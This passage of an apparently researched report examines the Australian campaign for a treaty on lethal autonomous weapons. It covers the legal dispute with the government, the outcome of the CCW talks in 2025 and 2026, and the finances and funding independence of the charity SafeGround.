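The campaign and its allies dispute each part of the government's case. The Human Rights Commission told the subcommittee that no mechanism forces states to carry out weapons reviews and that states need not disclose the results. This is a serious weakness because the public has to take the reviews on trust. But the campaign's treaty has a similar weakness. None of its three elements provides for inspection, and an inspector would struggle to tell a permitted drone from a prohibited one if only the software differed.

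Sanders is sympathetic to the system of control but warns that armed forces could adopt it superficially, because it largely describes what they do already. Responsibility could also spread so thinly across the stages that everyone assumes someone else has checked the law. She concludes that Australia still has to "fill in those blanks", including which legal judgments it will never delegate to a machine.

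Byrne replies that existing law depends on judgments no machine can make. In the podcast she discussed a proposal from Australia's research on ethical weapons to program a system never to fire on a red cross. An armed group could then protect its van by painting a red cross on it. Such simple rules are easy to exploit, though the same trick can fool a human soldier, and a machine that wrongly holds its fire makes the safer mistake. The commission goes further and doubts that any advance in technology would enable machines to weigh proportionality. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, told the subcommittee that existing law can in principle cope with new technologies, though many rules may need to be reinterpreted, and that the state remains responsible when no individual has the intent a crime requires. The subcommittee agreed with Liivoja and Defence.

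A central dispute in the UN talks was what type and degree of human involvement existing law requires, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2021). Australia and the campaign disagree about this, but settling it would not end their argument. Both accept that people can exercise control in advance. However, the campaign argues on grounds of human dignity that a machine must never choose a person to kill, however accurate it is, so better testing or review would not answer its objection. Existing law contains no such rule, so the campaign needs a new one.

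They also disagree about whether new rules should be legally binding. In *Australia is Lagging in its Approach to Autonomous Weapons*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs in 2023, Byrne quoted the government as saying that it "remains to be convinced new international law is required". She acknowledged that Australia had been more constructive that year, but complained that it backed measures on design and use only on the understanding that they were not legally required. She also wrote that the government, when asked directly, would not confirm that people would keep control over identifying, selecting and attacking targets. Defence replied that the chain of command remained accountable, which does not establish that people would control those decisions.

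### The UN talks in 2025 and 2026

On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee backed a resolution urging the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records. Australia probably voted in favour, since only thirteen states opposed or abstained. That would have fit its position, because the resolution left the work with the CCW. SafeGround says Australia was among the states that tried to narrow the previous year's resolution.

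The CCW's expert group had been working since 2024 on a draft called the rolling text. By the end of its final session, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Automated Decision Research, the coalition's monitoring arm, reported these figures in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Australia was the sixth most frequent speaker at the group's March session, but frequent speakers did not necessarily support a binding instrument. Of the 26 most active states, 13 favoured one, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position.

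The 76 states had endorsed versions of the text up to the start of the September session. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the group then adopted a heavily weakened report. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed over the following months.

The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, and a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Australia was not a sponsor. Early on the final Saturday, a much weaker draft still included wording to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3.30 am. States instead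 agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a target of 2028, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by the American network ABC News.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The deleted phrase, "prohibitions and restrictions", fairly summarises what the campaign wants in the treaty. The outcome suits Australia's stated position better, because talks continue in the CCW and no state has promised to accept new law. That does not make Australia responsible for it, since under the consensus rule Australia and every state that wanted a treaty must at least have let the decision through.

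SafeGround concluded in 2025 that the CCW could make no decisive progress, and it wants Australia to support a treaty in a more inclusive forum. Russia could not veto a treaty agreed there, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it. As Human Rights Watch points out, Australia has stayed out of treaty talks before, when other states negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

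## Money and staff

SafeGround coordinates the Australian campaign on very little money. In 2023 the whole charity took in about A$19,000 and spent about A$66,000, according to *Safe Ground Incorporated*, its profile on CivicGraph, a website that compiles Australian government registers. Savings covered the difference, and volunteers did much of the work.

### What "volunteer-run" means

SafeGround is run by volunteers. The unpaid members of its National Committee make the decisions, though a volunteer-run organisation may employ staff to carry them out.

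The same people do much of SafeGround's work. Its magazine, *Middle Ground* (2024), credits Mette Eliseussen, the charity's national coordinator, with design and layout. It also reports that she and two other committee members spent three weeks in the South Australian desert in October 2023, recording Aboriginal heritage on a missile range. The committee also includes a retired telecommunications engineer and the founder of a tea business.

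CivicGraph lists 17 volunteers and ten board members and officers. If the 17 include those ten, only seven volunteers are outside the leadership. A group this small is cheap to run and can change direction quickly, as SafeGround did in 2019, but a project may stall when one person leaves or gets busy.

Neither SafeGround nor the global coalition states whether Matilda Byrne is paid for coordinating the Australian campaign. SafeGround includes her on a committee of "dedicated volunteers", which suggests that she is unpaid. But she could volunteer on the committee and still be paid for coordinating the campaign, perhaps from a grant.

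Byrne is unlikely to have received a full-time salary, having combined the post with a PhD and casual lecturing at RMIT University. SafeGround spent a total of A$55,000 in 2022 and A$66,000 in 2023, which would barely have covered one ordinary salary, and it had other work to pay for. These figures are consistent with a part-time wage, an occasional fee or no pay.

The global coalition does have paid staff. It spent 105,738 Swiss francs on them in the last five months of 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots. That is more than SafeGround spent on everything in 2022 and 2023 combined.

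### SafeGround's accounts

The following figures, in Australian dollars, are CivicGraph's, compiled from the national charity register. All except the deficits are rounded.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 38,000 | 19,000 |
| Expenses | 55,000 | 66,000 |
| Deficit | 17,497 | 46,626 |
| Assets | 250,000 | 204,000 |

The figures are at least consistent with each other, since assets fell in 2023 by about the size of that year's deficit. As of June 2026, CivicGraph had no data after 2023, so it is unclear whether SafeGround's finances have since recovered.

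If SafeGround kept losing A$46,626 a year, its assets would last a little over four years, until late 2027 or the first half of 2028. At the average deficit for the two years, about A$32,000, they would last more than six. Neither estimate is a reliable forecast, because one expensive field trip could account for a bad year, and some of the assets may be equipment or money set aside for a particular project.

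These accounts cover all of SafeGround's work and don't give a separate budget for the Australian campaign. The charity was also researching wartime explosives in the Pacific and planning help for survivors in Solomon Islands. It shared the cost of the desert expedition with Griffith University and the company Camerapro. Some spending is hard to assign to one cause, such as the seed money SafeGround gave to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons on Trial*, an interactive documentary in which the audience acts as a jury after autonomous weapons kill two young Pasifika siblings. The film is about killer robots, but it is a separate production with development funding from Screen Queensland, a state agency.

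The accounts probably leave out some of the campaign's costs too. The coalition sponsored 19 campaigners, from Australia and 15 other countries, to attend UN talks in New York in May 2025. If it paid for their travel directly, SafeGround's accounts would not include that spending.

The coalition also supplies material that SafeGround would struggle to afford. SafeGround included *Immoral Code*, the coalition's short documentary about machines making life-and-death decisions, in an interfaith session for 50 people from religious groups around Australia. SafeGround's *To Our Supporters and Those Who Have Just Found Us* (2022) describes this session and two Zoom briefings for small island states, and mentions plans to show the film in Fiji. A few volunteers can reach many people for almost nothing with a borrowed film and video calls, but flying to New York to meet diplomats still costs money.

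### Why donations bring in so little

SafeGround received A$238 in donations in the latest year that CivicGraph covers. Nearly all of its revenue came from other sources, which CivicGraph does not break down. The charity has offered a free book to anyone who gives more than A$40.

Tax is one likely reason. ABN Lookup's *Current details for ABN 96 663 389 699*, an entry in the government's business register, dates SafeGround's registration as a charity to 1 January 2020, nearly a year after it joined the coalition. SafeGround has been exempt from income tax since the same day, but it is "not entitled to receive tax deductible gifts". Being able to receive them would be worth more to a charity that loses money than the income tax exemption, because deductions make giving cheaper. For a donor who pays tax at 30 cents in the dollar, a deductible gift of A$100 costs A$70 after tax, while the same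 gift to SafeGround costs the full A$100.

The status also helps with grants. In the Australian Science Media Centre's *Annual Report 2023-24*, the non-profit's chair welcomed its new status partly because the centre could now apply for more grants. SafeGround may therefore be missing out on money from Australian foundations as well as from individual donors.

Tax can't be the whole explanation, since many people give small sums without thinking about a deduction. SafeGround also makes giving a little awkward by asking donors to transfer money to its bank account or post a cheque. It used the motto "Never let lack of money get in the way of a good idea" to end an appeal for the desert project in the March 2024 issue of its magazine.

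Australian tax rules matter much less to overseas funders, which have no Australian tax bill to reduce. The global coalition is therefore a more natural source of money for the campaign than the Australian public.

### The small grants programme

The coalition started its small grants programme in 2018. The programme supported 79 activities in 2019, 58 of them national projects, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In the year to March 2021 the coalition made 82 grants, averaging about US$5,200.

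The grants cover short periods. The two cycles in the year to March 2024 ran from June to December and from January to March. A member can use a grant to pay for a report or a series of events, but hiring somebody on a grant that ends in three months would be risky.

The Stop Killer Robots coalition's *Annual Report 2021* (2024), *Annual Report 2022* and *Annual Report 2023* (2024) show that the programme has shrunk since 2021.

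| Year to March | Small grants (US$) | Coalition members | Grants per member (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 425,100 | 174 | 2,443 |
| 2022 | 417,000 | 183 | 2,279 |
| 2023 | 309,200 | 232 | 1,333 |
| 2024 | 224,900 | 253 | 889 |
| 2025 | 232,280 | 274 | 848 |

The last column is only a rough measure, because many members receive nothing in a given year. Still, the coalition was dividing just over half as much money among many more organisations.

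The coalition gave a smaller share of its money to members even as its total spending rose. In the year to March 2021, it spent 38% of its budget on supporting members' programmes. In the year to March 2025, small grants made up less than a fifth of its total spending of 1,834,096 dollars. The accounts in Mines Action Canada's *Biennial Report*, which give that total, do not specify Canadian or US dollars, but it was higher than in 2021 in either currency. In the meantime, the coalition had expanded its central staff and set up a research team. That may have been a sensible choice, since its staff can lobby diplomats in Geneva all year, but it left less for national campaigns like Australia's.

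### What reaches Australia

The coalition funded national projects in Australia and regional projects in the Pacific Islands in each of the three years to March 2025. In the year to March 2023, it also listed Fiji separately, so a grant may have paid for SafeGround's planned film screening there. The coalition does not publish how much each country or member received, and any of its Australian members could have applied for funding.

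SafeGround confirms that it received at least one grant, which it used to write a three-page briefing urging Pacific governments to send their views to the UN Secretary-General for a report on autonomous weapons. It does not disclose the amount. Based on SafeGround's revenue, the coalition paid it at most about A$19,000 in 2023, and possibly much less, unless SafeGround recorded a grant in a different year.

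### The donors behind the coalition

Most of the coalition's money comes from private donors through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva. For years the foundation passed this money to Mines Action Canada, which handled the coalition's finances. The coalition then awarded grants to its members. In its report for the year to March 2021, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots described the source as "an anonymous, Geneva-based group of private donors". Foundations supplied 97% of its revenue that year, while donations through its website and workplace giving raised US$670.

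Later reports list one other donor, United Peace International, a private Japanese body that paid for outreach and advocacy. The Stop Killer Robots coalition has recognised the risk of relying so heavily on one source, and made finding more donors and securing multi-year funding its priority for 2025. It has since added a fundraising function to its newsletter, and in late 2026 it was advertising for a head of communications and "resource mobilisation" (fundraising).

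In 2025 most of the money still came through the Swiss foundation. The coalition's first accounts as an independent Swiss association cover August to December 2025 and list income of about 1.2 million francs and a surplus of 734,763 francs. The surplus should give the coalition some protection if a donor withdraws, but it may overstate the coalition's wealth, because Mines Action Canada was still handing over the finances and may have been paying some of the bills. The association spent 68,351 francs on national programmes, but the accounts don't break this down by country.

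### Is SafeGround "completely independent"?

SafeGround says on its donations page that it is "completely independent" and depends on donations and grants. These statements can both be true if "independent" means that no government, party or company controls it, and there is no sign that one does. The claim of independence is less convincing if it means that funders have no influence.

The coalition's steering committee oversees the small grants, which are meant to promote the treaty the coalition wants. SafeGround would presumably struggle to get one for a project arguing that existing law is good enough. The grants probably affect which projects SafeGround takes on more than what it believes, since it already wanted a treaty when it joined. The two organisations' interests coincided in the Pacific campaign, since SafeGround already worked in the region and the coalition wanted votes at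 the UN.

The donors' anonymity is a bigger problem for the claim because outsiders cannot check whether the people behind the Swiss foundation have other interests in military technology or arms control. SafeGround may not know who they are either. Nothing suggests that these donors have tried to steer the Australian campaign, but the public cannot verify that they haven't.

For now, SafeGround's savings give it more independence than its income does. Savings paid for about 70% of its spending in 2023, so SafeGround would have covered most of its costs itself even if all its revenue that year had come from the coalition. It could turn down a grant it disliked and keep operating for a few years. Each deficit reduces that independence, and without more Australian donors SafeGround would have to cut its work or rely more on the coalition, which depends on a few private donors in Geneva.
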